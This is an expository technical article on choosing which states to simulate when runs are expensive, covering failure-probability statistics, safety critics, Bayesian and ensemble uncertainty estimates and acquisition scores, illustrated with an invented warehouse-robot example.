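# Choosing which states to simulate when runs are expensive: targeted data collection for learning risk

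## What a state's risk is and why simulated runs are scarce

Targeted data collection for learning risk is a group of methods for choosing which situations to simulate when each run is expensive. The methods aim to learn how dangerous each situation is from a small number of runs, by simulating the situations whose danger is least known. They are most useful for robots, self-driving cars and aircraft systems, because testing an unfinished machine in the real world can hurt people.

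A *state* is a complete description of a situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving, what it is carrying and where the nearest person stands. A simulator is a program that computes the next state from the current one, using rules for physics, sensors and the behaviour of anyone else nearby. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. A *run* starts the simulator in some state and has the robot follow the policy until the episode ends. The *deployment distribution* describes how often each state occurs where the robot will eventually work, since some states come up all day and others once a month.

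### Risk as a probability

The risk of a state is the probability that a run from that state, under a given policy, ends in failure. The same starting state can turn out well or badly, depending, for example, on whether a pedestrian steps out or stays on the kerb. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls such events disturbances. It scores each run 1 if it breaks the safety requirement and 0 if it does not, and defines the failure probability as the expected score under a model of how likely each disturbance is. The model of disturbances therefore matters as much as the physics. If the simulated pedestrians are too careful, every risk estimate will be too low, no matter how many runs are used.

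Risk also depends on the policy as much as on the state. A wet ramp that is harmless under a cautious policy may be deadly under a fast one, so old risk estimates become out of date when the policy changes.

Each run shows only whether a failure occurred. If a state's risk is 0.5, the outcome of the next run from it stays unpredictable no matter how many runs came before. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. More runs do reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the risk itself.

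The other common definition of risk is expected cumulative cost. Each step of a run carries a cost, for example 1 for every collision, and the designer limits the expected total: E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d, where d is the permitted budget. Often a discount makes later costs count for less. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that meeting such a budget on average guarantees nothing about any single run. The average can also hide how often runs go wrong. If one policy collides once in 10% of its runs and another collides ten times in 1% of its runs, both have an expected cost of 0.1, but the first is ten times as likely to have a collision in a given run. The two definitions of risk coincide in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), where the only cost is a 1 at failure, which ends the run, so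 the expected total equals the probability of failing.

### What a safety critic does with the number

A learned function that predicts risk goes by the name of *safety critic*. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one that takes a state s and a proposed action a and returns an estimate of the probability of failing later. It rests on a recursion:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

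Here I(s) is 1 if the robot has already failed in state s and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The risk is 1 if the robot has already failed, and otherwise it is the expected risk at the next step multiplied by γ. Because each step's risk depends on the next step's, a fall at the end of a run can raise the estimates for the steps that led up to it. However, a γ below 1 understates the risk of distant failures. With γ = 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away enters the estimate as 0.37.

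While the robot acts, the critic filters the several actions the policy proposes, discarding those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The robot picks among the rest, or takes the least risky action if none remain. Srinivasan and colleagues used this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk faster than before. It fell in about 5% of episodes while learning, and roughly three times as often without the critic. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and went straight across with a threshold of 0.2. An error in the estimated risk as large as the difference between those thresholds could therefore also change the route.

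Later designs treat the risk estimate differently. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately train the critic to overestimate risk, and cut failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, predict only whether the robot will stay on its feet over the next few steps, and adjust a doubtful action only as much as needed instead of discarding it. In their simulated walking tests, a horizon of 25 steps (half a second) was the best compromise. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to be overcautious. Some critics do not output a probability of failure. The one in *FAITH* (2026) returns a value whose sign separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

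All of them learn from runs, and the guarantee that Srinivasan and colleagues prove for their filter assumes that the training data cover the states and actions the robot will encounter later. In a state that no run has visited, the critic still returns a number, but it is extrapolated from the states that runs did visit.

### The price of a run

Covering every state would be easy if simulated runs took no time. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports how long tests of driving software take in two current simulators. An emergency-braking test in CARLA, which has detailed physics and simulated sensors, took about 30 seconds on average. A highway lane-change test in BeamNG.tech, which also models how vehicle bodies deform, took about 320 seconds. Both figures include the overhead of choosing the tests. A six-hour session in BeamNG.tech completed 60 to 90 tests. The whole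 study required more than 27,000 simulations and about 480 hours of computing.

Much of a run's time goes into simulating camera and laser-scanner readings and physics, especially contact. In *Learning the Right Abstraction*, Zhang and Negrut (2026) found that the running time of their high-fidelity robot simulator grows sharply as the contact model becomes more complex. They measure speed by the real-time factor, the number of simulated seconds per real second. A factor below 1 means the simulation runs slower than real time.

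Not every simulator is this slow. Simulators that run many copies of a robot in parallel on graphics processors have made some kinds of training fast, and Ju and colleagues trained their walking robot on one. Gao and colleagues note that detailed rendering and memory limit this approach. A simpler simulator is another way to save time, but the simple ones in *SimFusion* were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones, and they missed most of the failures. Of the scenarios that failed in the detailed simulator, 11% also failed in the simple one for one driving system and 25% for the other. The two simulators agreed mainly on scenarios where nothing went wrong, so the simple one is a poor substitute for learning risk.

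### Why random sampling fails when failures are rare

If the true failure rate is p and a tester makes N runs from states drawn at random from the deployment distribution, the expected number of failures is N × p. The tester therefore needs 1/p runs to expect one failure, and even then has about a 37% chance of seeing none.

What does a clean record support, then? If the failure rate were ε, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every ε for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest rate still standing:

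ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Gao and colleagues calculate that a robot's failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. After 60 the bound is 4.9%, which barely rules out a robot that fails one time in twenty, a rate that would be dangerous in most workplaces.

By the same formula, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below ε takes about 3/ε runs with no failures. For a rate of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 runs, which would take one machine eleven days at 320 seconds per run.

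Measuring a small rate takes far more runs than bounding it. The estimated rate, failures divided by runs, has variance p(1 − p)/N, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets out. The relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by p, is about 1/√(pN) when p is small, so an error of 10% requires N = 100/p. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten, with a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ requiring about 10ʳ⁺² samples. A rate of one in a thousand therefore requires about 100,000 runs, or roughly a year on the same machine.

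With a small budget, plain random sampling usually misses rare failures entirely. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) tests the method on a structure with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000, repeating the test 30 times at each budget. At small budgets, most repetitions contained no failures and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. The method is unbiased, so its estimates would average to the true probability over endless repetitions, but a tester who can run only one repetition will most likely report that the structure never fails.

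By the same arithmetic, proving a self-driving car safe through accumulated driving would take millions or billions of miles, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025). Accumulating simulated miles is not enough either. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that a mileage total is weak evidence until someone shows which situations the miles contained, and that rare, severe hazards may hardly appear in ordinary traffic.

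A tester who chooses the starting states can partly avoid this problem by starting runs where failure is likely, then correcting the overall risk estimate with importance weights (how often a state occurs in deployment divided by how often the tester sampled it). But showing that one particular state has a risk below ε still takes about 3/ε failure-free runs from that state, unless evidence from similar states can replace some of them or the tester also steers the disturbances during the run.

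### A warehouse robot with 100 runs left

In a small invented example of this choice, a robot carries goods around a warehouse under a fixed policy. Each run starts in one of four kinds of state: open floor, a crossing where people and forklifts pass, a ramp, or the loading dock. The learner knows how often each kind occurs and has made 102 runs. The last column of the table gives the true risks, which the learner cannot see.

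| Starting state | Share of deployment | Runs so far | Failures | Highest risk the runs allow (95%) | True risk (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90% | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 0.01 |
| Crossing | 8% | 40 | 20 | about 64% | 0.5 |
| Ramp | 1.5% | 2 | 0 | 78% | 0.1 |
| Dock | 0.5% | 0 | none | 100% | 0.3 |

One hundred runs remain, which will take about nine hours at 320 seconds each. If their starting states were drawn at random from the deployment distribution, around 90 runs would start on the open floor, 8 at the crossing, and one or two on the ramp. There is a 61% chance that no run would start at the dock, in which case the learner would gain no new information about it.

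Whether that is a bad outcome depends on what the runs are for.

Someone building a safety critic needs a *risk map*, a usable risk estimate for every state, because the filter must work wherever the robot is. The estimates for the open floor and the crossing are fairly good. The map has almost no information about the ramp and the dock, so it doesn't show that the dock's risk is 0.3.

A safety inspector may want only one overall failure rate for the robot in service. The true value is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.015 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.052, or 5.2%. The dock has little effect on this rate, since it would contribute only half a percentage point even if every run from it failed. The open floor has had no failures so far, but it could still contribute between 0 and 4.4 points. The inspector should therefore use many of the remaining runs on the open floor.

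The warehouse's owner wants *a policy that works in deployment*, which requires changing how the robot behaves. The crossing produces 4 of the 5.2 percentage points. Its risk is already fairly well established, so more runs there would add little to the map, but better driving there would prevent the most failures. A state's contribution to the total depends on how often the robot encounters it as well as how dangerous it is. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* similarly observes that software faults do not all contribute equally to the risk in operation.

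Researchers who test finished systems divide the work differently. Corso and colleagues separate finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. According to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), estimating the probability can accomplish all three, because doing it properly produces a distribution of failures that includes examples and shows which is most likely. However, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) argues that sampling designed to estimate one overall figure is inefficient at finding rare failures, while choosing scenarios by uncertainty alone may lead to ones that are not critical. The warehouse example supports the second view when runs are this few. An inspector could estimate the overall failure rate to within a percentage point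 without visiting the dock, and so learn nothing about the dock, where the robot fails three times in ten.

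## Measuring how little is known about a state

To send runs to the states whose risk is least known, a tester needs a number for the epistemic uncertainty about each one.

### Counts and a Beta posterior

The simplest method uses only the numbers of runs and failures. The tester starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the risk before any run, and updates it with each outcome to get a *posterior*. A uniform prior treats every risk between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n runs with k failures, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its mean m and variance v are

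m = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

v = m(1 − m) / (n + 3)

The mean is the predicted risk, and the standard deviation √v measures how far the true risk is likely to lie from it. In the warehouse example, the 102 runs so far give these values:

| Starting state | Runs | Failures | Predicted risk | Standard deviation | Epistemic share of the next run's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 60 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
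| Crossing | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.076 | 2.3% |
| Ramp | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.194 | 20% |
| Dock | 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.289 | 33% |

The crossing and the dock both have a predicted risk of 0.5, but only the dock is unknown. At the crossing the figure rests on 40 runs, and at the dock it comes entirely from the prior. The next run is equally hard to predict in both places, since an outcome of 0 or 1 with mean 0.5 has variance 0.25. That variance splits exactly into two parts:

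m(1 − m) = v + E[p(1 − p)]

Here p is the true risk and E averages over the posterior. The term v is the epistemic variance, and the other term is the aleatoric variance, which would remain even if the tester knew p. The epistemic and aleatoric terms are 0.006 and 0.244 at the crossing, and 0.083 and 0.167 at the dock.

These numbers depend heavily on the prior where runs are few. Suppose the tester believes that most places in a warehouse are safe and starts from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has a mean of 0.05. The standard deviation is then 0.048 for the dock and 0.061 for the crossing, so the dock appears to be better known even though no runs have started there.

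Where new data come from also matters. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data would remove, without specifying where the data come from, but Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some of it survives any amount of data from the wrong place. In the warehouse, no number of runs on the open floor changes the dock's standard deviation, while one run at the dock lowers it from 0.289 to 0.236. If a share η of randomly drawn data comes from the unknown region, drawing far fewer than 1/η samples (200 runs for the dock) hardly reduces the uncertainty there.

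Counting works when there are only four kinds of state. In a real simulator, speed, load and position vary continuously, so no state recurs exactly and nearly every count is zero.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process lets a run from one state inform the estimates for similar states. The tester chooses a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that sets how strongly the values at two states x and x′ are correlated. A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how fast it falls. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, give the resulting posterior. With a prior mean of zero, it is

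mean: μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

The vector y holds the results of the n runs so far, and σ² is the noise variance of a single result. The vector kₓ holds the kernel values between x and each simulated state, and the matrix K holds those between every pair of simulated states. The mean is a weighted sum of past results. The variance is its prior value, k(x, x), minus a reduction due to nearby runs.

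With a single noise-free run, the variance is 1 − k². It is 0.22 at half a length scale from the run, 0.63 at one length scale and 0.98 at two. The length scale therefore determines how far from a run the variance stays low. A length scale that is too long makes the risk at the dock appear known after two runs on the ramp, while one that is too short makes the method no better than counting runs.

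The variance depends only on where the runs started, not on their results y. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to score, without any outcomes, how unfamiliar a situation is to a trained robot policy. But an unexpected failure does not raise the uncertainty around it unless the tester also refits the kernel. The formulas also assume bell-shaped noise, so for pass-or-fail outcomes the tester has to squash the function to between 0 and 1 and approximate the posterior.

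Exact computation requires factorising the n × n matrix K + σ²I, which takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight. For 100 runs of several minutes each, this time is negligible. It becomes a problem when every time step counts as a data point, since 100 runs of 500 steps give 50,000 points. Keller and colleagues found exact computation practical up to about 10,000 points. Approximations are faster, but some distort the variance. Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that one common kind, which replaces the kernel with a fixed set of random features, can systematically understate uncertainty away from the data.

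Distance between states is also a poor guide when a state includes camera images. A neural network can first convert the images into a short list of features, and the kernel then compares those features. But *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variance stays low if the network gives an unfamiliar scene the same features as a familiar one.

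### Ensembles of neural networks

An ensemble of networks does not require choosing a kernel. The tester trains several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, often on different subsets of the data, and uses the spread of their predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. Training makes the networks agree where data are plentiful, but they extrapolate differently where data are missing. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to make each prediction.

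When each member predicts a probability of failure, the split into two kinds of uncertainty usually relies on entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is largest at a probability of 0.5. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives it as

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

If all five members predict 0.5 for the crossing, the total entropy is 0.69, all of it from uncertainty within the individual predictions, and the disagreement is zero. If they predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the dock, the average prediction is also 0.5 and the total entropy is still 0.69, but disagreement accounts for 0.18 of the total.

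A critic that predicts cumulative cost needs a different split, because a run's cost can take many values. Each member of the ensemble then predicts a whole distribution of total cost, described by its quantiles (the values that the cost stays below in, say, 10%, 50% and 90% of runs). Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, start from a decomposition that earlier researchers introduced. Write θ(τ, ψ) for the value that member ψ predicts at quantile τ. Then

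total variance = E_τ[Var_ψ θ] + Var_τ[E_ψ θ]

The epistemic term, E_τ[Var_ψ θ], is the variance across members at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric term, Var_τ[E_ψ θ], is the variance across quantiles after averaging the members' predictions at each quantile. For example, if one member predicts costs of 0, 3 and 3 at three quantiles and another predicts 0, 3 and 9, they differ only at the top quantile. The variance there is 9, so the epistemic term is 9/3 = 3. The averaged predictions are 0, 3 and 6, so the aleatoric term is their variance, 6, and the total is 9.

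This decomposition misses any error that all members share. If every member starts with identical weights, the disagreement is zero however wrong the prediction is. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the squared distance between the average prediction and the observed learning target. The extra term catches shared errors, but a single observed target is noisy, so the estimate again includes some randomness. The term also requires an observed outcome, so it can help rank stored experience but not states that no run has reached.

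### The noise trap

A learner that cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty may use all its simulation runs on noise. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which an agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly finds a television showing random pictures and never leaves. The television may already be on, or the agent may accidentally switch it on with a remote control. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the failure as confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

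In the warehouse, the crossing causes the same problem as the television. Suppose the learner knows all four risks exactly and uses them as its predictions. Its average squared error per run is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the crossing, 0.21 at the dock, 0.09 on the ramp and 0.01 on the open floor. A learner that chose states by prediction error would keep returning to the crossing, even though it had nothing left to learn there.

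Carrasco-Davis and colleagues demonstrated the effect with five slot machines that pay the same on average but differ in noise, with standard deviations from 0.1 to about 2. A learner that chose machines in proportion to its prediction error on each one picked the noisiest too often and neglected the most stable. Choosing machines by the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty corrected this and nearly matched the result of a learner that knew its true errors.

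Measuring novelty does not stop an agent from being drawn to noise, because noise can keep producing new states. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a novelty-seeking agent in a grid of rooms spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television as a goal-directed agent did. It covered 91% of the enlarged set of states, compared with 36% for the goal-directed agent, but most of the extra states were useless. The television had a modest effect on the task itself, cutting the novelty-seeking agent's success rate by about 11% and the goal-directed agent's by about 8%. The lost time would matter more if each visit required a five-minute simulation.

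### Learning from moving targets

In the warehouse example, each run ends in a recorded success or failure that never changes. Most safety critics instead learn through the recursion in the previous section, where the target for a state is the critic's own estimate of the risk at the next state. If the critic wrongly rates the dock as safe, it will also underestimate the risk on the approach to the dock. When all members of an ensemble learn from one shared target, more data from the approach makes them agree on the wrong value. The targets also change whenever the critic or the policy does.

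Uncertainty about later states must also propagate back through the recursion to earlier ones. At the top of the ramp, the next state may be perfectly predictable, but the robot's long-run risk is still uncertain if little is known about the states it will reach after that.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested how well ensemble-like networks estimate their uncertainty about a state. They froze a policy for swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, so that only the estimates could change, and averaged 16 simulated runs from each test state to get reference values. Ordinary training gave almost the same uncertainty in frequently visited states as in rarely visited ones. Training separate parts of the network for the expected reward and for the uncertainty kept uncertainty low in frequently visited states and high elsewhere. On a simulated running robot, the improvement depended on the length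 scale. Value predictions for rarely visited pole states were often still poor, so the separate training mainly helped identify which predictions not to trust.

Using the outcomes of complete runs as targets avoids the circularity. This is less efficient, because each run then provides one pass-or-fail result for its starting state, while the recursion uses data from every step.

### Agreement far from the data

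Ensembles are least reliable in gaps in the data, where a tester most needs them. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained a ten-member ensemble on three tight clusters of 50 points each. In the gaps between clusters, the members agreed closely but were wrong. A related method, which gives each member a random network as its prior, failed in the same way. Its random networks were almost straight lines over the whole range, and fixing a straight line at two clusters also fixes it in between. Replacing these networks with random functions that vary everywhere kept the uncertainty high in the gaps.

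Disagreement between ensemble members sometimes rises outside the data, but too little. *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates this with an ensemble that is slightly underconfident where data are dense and overconfident beyond them. Multiplying all its uncertainties by one factor cannot correct both errors. The method can correct both because it uses separate factors for the disagreement between members and the uncertainty each member predicts.

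Young argues that disagreement among ensemble members depends more on the training procedure than on how much is known. In one of his constructions, a hidden coin flip determines whether a query state has a risk of 0.1 or 0.9, and the available data contain no information about the flip. Networks trained across many versions of this problem all learn to predict 0.5, the best hedge. In an eight-member ensemble, disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

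Young's other result concerns linear models with more parameters than data points, all trained to fit the same dataset perfectly. The variance between ensemble members is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of the query x that the data leave undetermined and α is the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling α therefore quadruples the apparent uncertainty, even though the data haven't changed. The correct variance is τ²‖Px‖², where τ is the spread of the prior. The two differ only by a constant factor, so the ensemble still ranks queries in the right order. That is enough for choosing the next state to simulate, but not for deciding whether a state is safe. Real ensembles fall somewhere between Young's two cases, and only tests can show how they behave.

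### Tests against real errors

Such tests usually report one of three measures. *Coverage* is how often the true value falls inside an interval meant to contain it 95% of the time. *Rank correlation* is 1 if larger uncertainties always go with larger errors, and 0 if the two are unrelated. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

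Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA compared three uncertainty estimators on surrogates that predict air pressure and friction over a car's surface. The estimators were a Gaussian process on network features, a five-member ensemble, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network on each of 20 passes and compares the results. They trained the surrogates on 3,252 fastbacks, and the test cars included 100 new fastbacks and 100 estate cars.

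| Method | Coverage, raw | Coverage after rescaling | Rank correlation with error | Rise in pressure error on estate cars | Rise in uncertainty on estate cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90% | 95% | 0.73 | 23.5% | 3.9% |
| Dropout | 51% | 95% | 0.56 | 18.3% | 2.9% |
| Ensemble | 68% | 95% | 0.55 | 34.6% | 10.8% |

The raw intervals were too narrow, but multiplying them by factors fitted on 100 separate fastbacks corrected this for other fastbacks. The rankings were useful even without this correction. On estate cars, errors grew much faster than uncertainty, which no constant factor can fix. The same happened in a test on aircraft wing sections at steeper and shallower angles than in training, where the Gaussian process's typical error was 4.7 times what its rescaled uncertainty implied. Its good coverage on cars came mostly from a learned term for the surrogate's remaining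 errors, and epistemic uncertainty made up about a tenth of its total standard deviation.

A method can recognise unfamiliar inputs well yet rank its errors poorly. On eight standard regression datasets with the middle third of the range held out, Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble detected unfamiliar inputs that were predicted badly with an AUROC of 0.734, while their best random prior reached 0.844. But the ensemble's uncertainty correlated better with its errors, averaging 0.304 against 0.176 for that prior. *Reading the Room* (2026) found a wider gap in a *world model*, a network that predicts what an agent will observe next. A five-model ensemble detected novel inputs with an AUROC of 0.966, but on one test set it detected the model's confusion with an AUROC of only 0.550.

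Predictions several steps ahead are harder still. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), ensemble disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with a world model's error one step ahead, and flagged the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. By 11 to 15 steps ahead, the correlation had fallen to about 0.2. When all steps were pooled, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did, because error and disagreement both grow with time. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Disagreement in its robot model ranked errors well, and better than the size of the model's own predicted step, which requires no extra computation. However, the pre-specified comparison, on whole trajectories, was inconclusive.

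Keller and colleagues came closest to testing uncertainty against risk by comparing it with how often a robot arm failed. They used ten simulated household tasks with 50 starting situations each, and ran the policy three times from each situation. Across tasks, the rank correlation between low uncertainty and success was 0.75 to 0.77 for their Gaussian-process scores and 0.75 for the best score from a two-policy ensemble. The number of training demonstrations for each task correlated more strongly with success, at 0.82. Within a task, the Gaussian-process scores and the two main ensemble scores separated failures from successes with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.61.

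Part of the reason is that there was little to predict within a task. After ten rounds of extra training, 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs of the same situation. When the researchers altered the camera images or the instructions, the AUROC within tasks rose to between 0.75 and 0.79. Some changes that the scores detected easily did little harm, so unfamiliar situations were not always dangerous. The Gaussian-process score that used the policy's existing features took 0.8 minutes of GPU time to score 500 situations, compared with 38.8 minutes for the best-correlated ensemble score.

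## Scoring states to decide which to simulate next

Even with an uncertainty estimate for every state, the tester still has to choose where to start the next run. To do this, the tester computes an *acquisition score* for each candidate state and simulates the state with the best score. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes the loop that such methods share. The tester fits a surrogate (a fast statistical model that predicts the outcome of an expensive run and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction) to the runs so far, scores the candidates, simulates the best one, adds the result to the data and repeats until the budget runs out. The choice of score matters a great deal, since in the warehouse example two reasonable scores rank the four kinds of state in opposite orders.

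### Standard deviation, entropy and information gain

The simplest score is the posterior standard deviation of the risk, √v. It favours states with few runs nearby, so in the warehouse it ranks the dock first, then the ramp, the crossing and the open floor.

Its weakness is that it ignores how often a state occurs and whether any decision depends on it. The dock comes first even if the robot goes there once a year and nobody's decision depends on the answer. Continuous state spaces make this worse, because the highest scores tend to lie at the extremes of the permitted range, such as full speed with the heaviest load in the tightest corner. A tester can use a large part of the simulation budget on combinations that hardly ever occur.

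*Predictive entropy* measures how unpredictable the next result is. For a pass-or-fail run with predicted risk m it is

H(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m)

*Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (2022) points out that entropy rises with the predictive variance when the surrogate predicts a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, such as the robot's smallest distance from a person. The two scores then rank states the same way. For pass-or-fail results they can disagree. The crossing and the dock both have an entropy of 0.69, because the formula uses only the predicted risk, not the number of runs behind it. Because of this noise trap, a tester using entropy would be as likely to return to the crossing, after 40 runs there, as to try the dock for the first time. Entropy is a reasonable score only when the simulator is deterministic, since a prediction of 0.5 must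 then come from ignorance.

*Expected information gain* subtracts the noise. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) defines it as the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior after one more result, and shows that this equals

H(m) − E[H(p)]

This is the disagreement term from the entropy split for ensembles, with the average taken over the posterior for the true risk p. The method is usually called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). At the crossing the score is 0.693 − 0.681 = 0.012, since almost all the entropy is noise. At the dock it is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193. The ramp scores 0.104 and the open floor 0.007, so the states rank in the same order as they do by standard deviation.

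Information gain is estimated from model disagreement, so errors in the model carry over to the score. If the members of an ensemble agree on a wrong answer, the score is close to zero, and the loop may never simulate the state that would expose the error. The score also weights information about every state equally, whether or not the state matters.

### Closeness to the safe/unsafe boundary

A safety critic that discards actions above a risk threshold does not need exact risks everywhere. It needs to put each state on the correct side of the threshold. If c is the threshold, μ(x) the surrogate's prediction and s(x) its standard deviation, the natural score is

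U(x) = |μ(x) − c| / s(x)

and the tester simulates the state where U is smallest. A small U means that the prediction is near the threshold, or very uncertain, or both. With a bell-shaped posterior, the chance that the surrogate has put the state on the wrong side is Φ(−U), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance is 50% at U = 0, 16% at U = 1 and 2.3% at U = 2.

Suppose the warehouse robot's critic uses a threshold of 0.2. The chance of misclassification, computed exactly from the Beta posteriors, is 49% for the ramp and 20% for the dock. For the crossing and the open floor it is below 0.01%. The ramp therefore comes first, even though the dock's risk is less well known, because the ramp's predicted risk of 0.25 is so close to the threshold.

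Boundary scores can go wrong when a state's true risk equals the threshold. If both are 0.5, the state would remain hard to classify no matter how many runs started there, so a sampler using the score would keep selecting it.

They also depend on the surrogate having found the boundary. If no run has yet come near a region of failures, the surrogate predicts that the whole region is safe, leaving no boundary there to refine. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, measured how often this happens on simulated systems that fail if any one of four components fails, so that the failures form several separate regions. A common search for the best-scoring state, which climbs the score from several starting points, got the probability of at least one region wrong by more than a factor of two in 59 of 60 runs of the whole procedure. Across all the search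 methods, 198 runs misjudged a region this badly, and all of them underestimated the overall failure probability, which is worse for a safety test than errors that average out.

### Weighting by deployment frequency

An obvious way to avoid wasting runs on states that hardly occur is to multiply the score by w(x), the share of deployment that state x accounts for. Multiplying the standard deviation by w reverses the warehouse order, so the open floor now comes first (0.0143), followed by the crossing (0.0061), the ramp (0.0029) and the dock (0.0014).

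Weighting affects each score differently. Weighted entropy gives the same reversed order, but weighted information gain ranks the ramp second, with the dock and the crossing nearly tied behind it. The boundary score hardly changes, because the misclassification chance for the two common states is so close to zero that even a weight of 0.9 does not raise it above the ramp's.

Boundary scores need some form of weighting in a continuous state space. Yeh explains that U falls to zero everywhere along the predicted boundary, including parts where no real state will ever lie, so an unrestricted search may select states there. One solution is to multiply the misclassification chance by the density of the deployment distribution. Another is to draw a large pool of states from that distribution and search only the pool, which excludes the remote parts of the boundary without an explicit weight. Pool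 search was the safer choice in Yeh's tests. On problems with a single failure region, methods that placed their runs close to the most likely failure tended to leave the rest of the region marked safe, which again made the estimated failure probability too low. Yeh suspects that the density weight caused this but did not isolate its effect, and recommends pool search by default and a coverage check with any method.

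Multiplying by w is a rough way to account for deployment, because it treats a state's uncertainty as if one run could remove it. Two other scores measure how much a run would help. One is the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, which *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) describes as the mutual information between the result at the candidate state and the result at a state drawn at random from the test distribution. In the warehouse, the dock and the ramp each have an EPIG of about 0.00028, compared with 0.00009 for the open floor and 0.00002 for the crossing. The open floor scores low despite its 90% share because nearly all its runs succeed, so one more result there hardly changes the prediction for the next.

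The other is *stepwise uncertainty reduction*. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments*, derived it for testers who want one overall failure probability α. The score of a state x is the squared error expected to remain in the estimate of α after one more run from x:

J(x) = E[(α − α̂ₙ₊₁)² | next run at x]

and the tester picks the state where J is smallest. In the warehouse this has an exact solution. A state whose posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b has variance v, and one more run should lower that variance by v / (a + b + 1) on average. The overall rate is the sum of each state's risk times its frequency w, so the expected reduction in its variance is

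w² · v / (a + b + 1)

For the open floor, a = 1 and b = 61, which gives a score of 0.81 × 0.000252 / 63 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The ramp scores 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, the crossing 0.87 × 10⁻⁶ and the dock 0.69 × 10⁻⁶. The ramp overtakes the crossing because an extra run adds much more information after two runs than after forty. The scores change with every result, and after 16 more runs on the open floor without a failure, the ramp would have the highest score.

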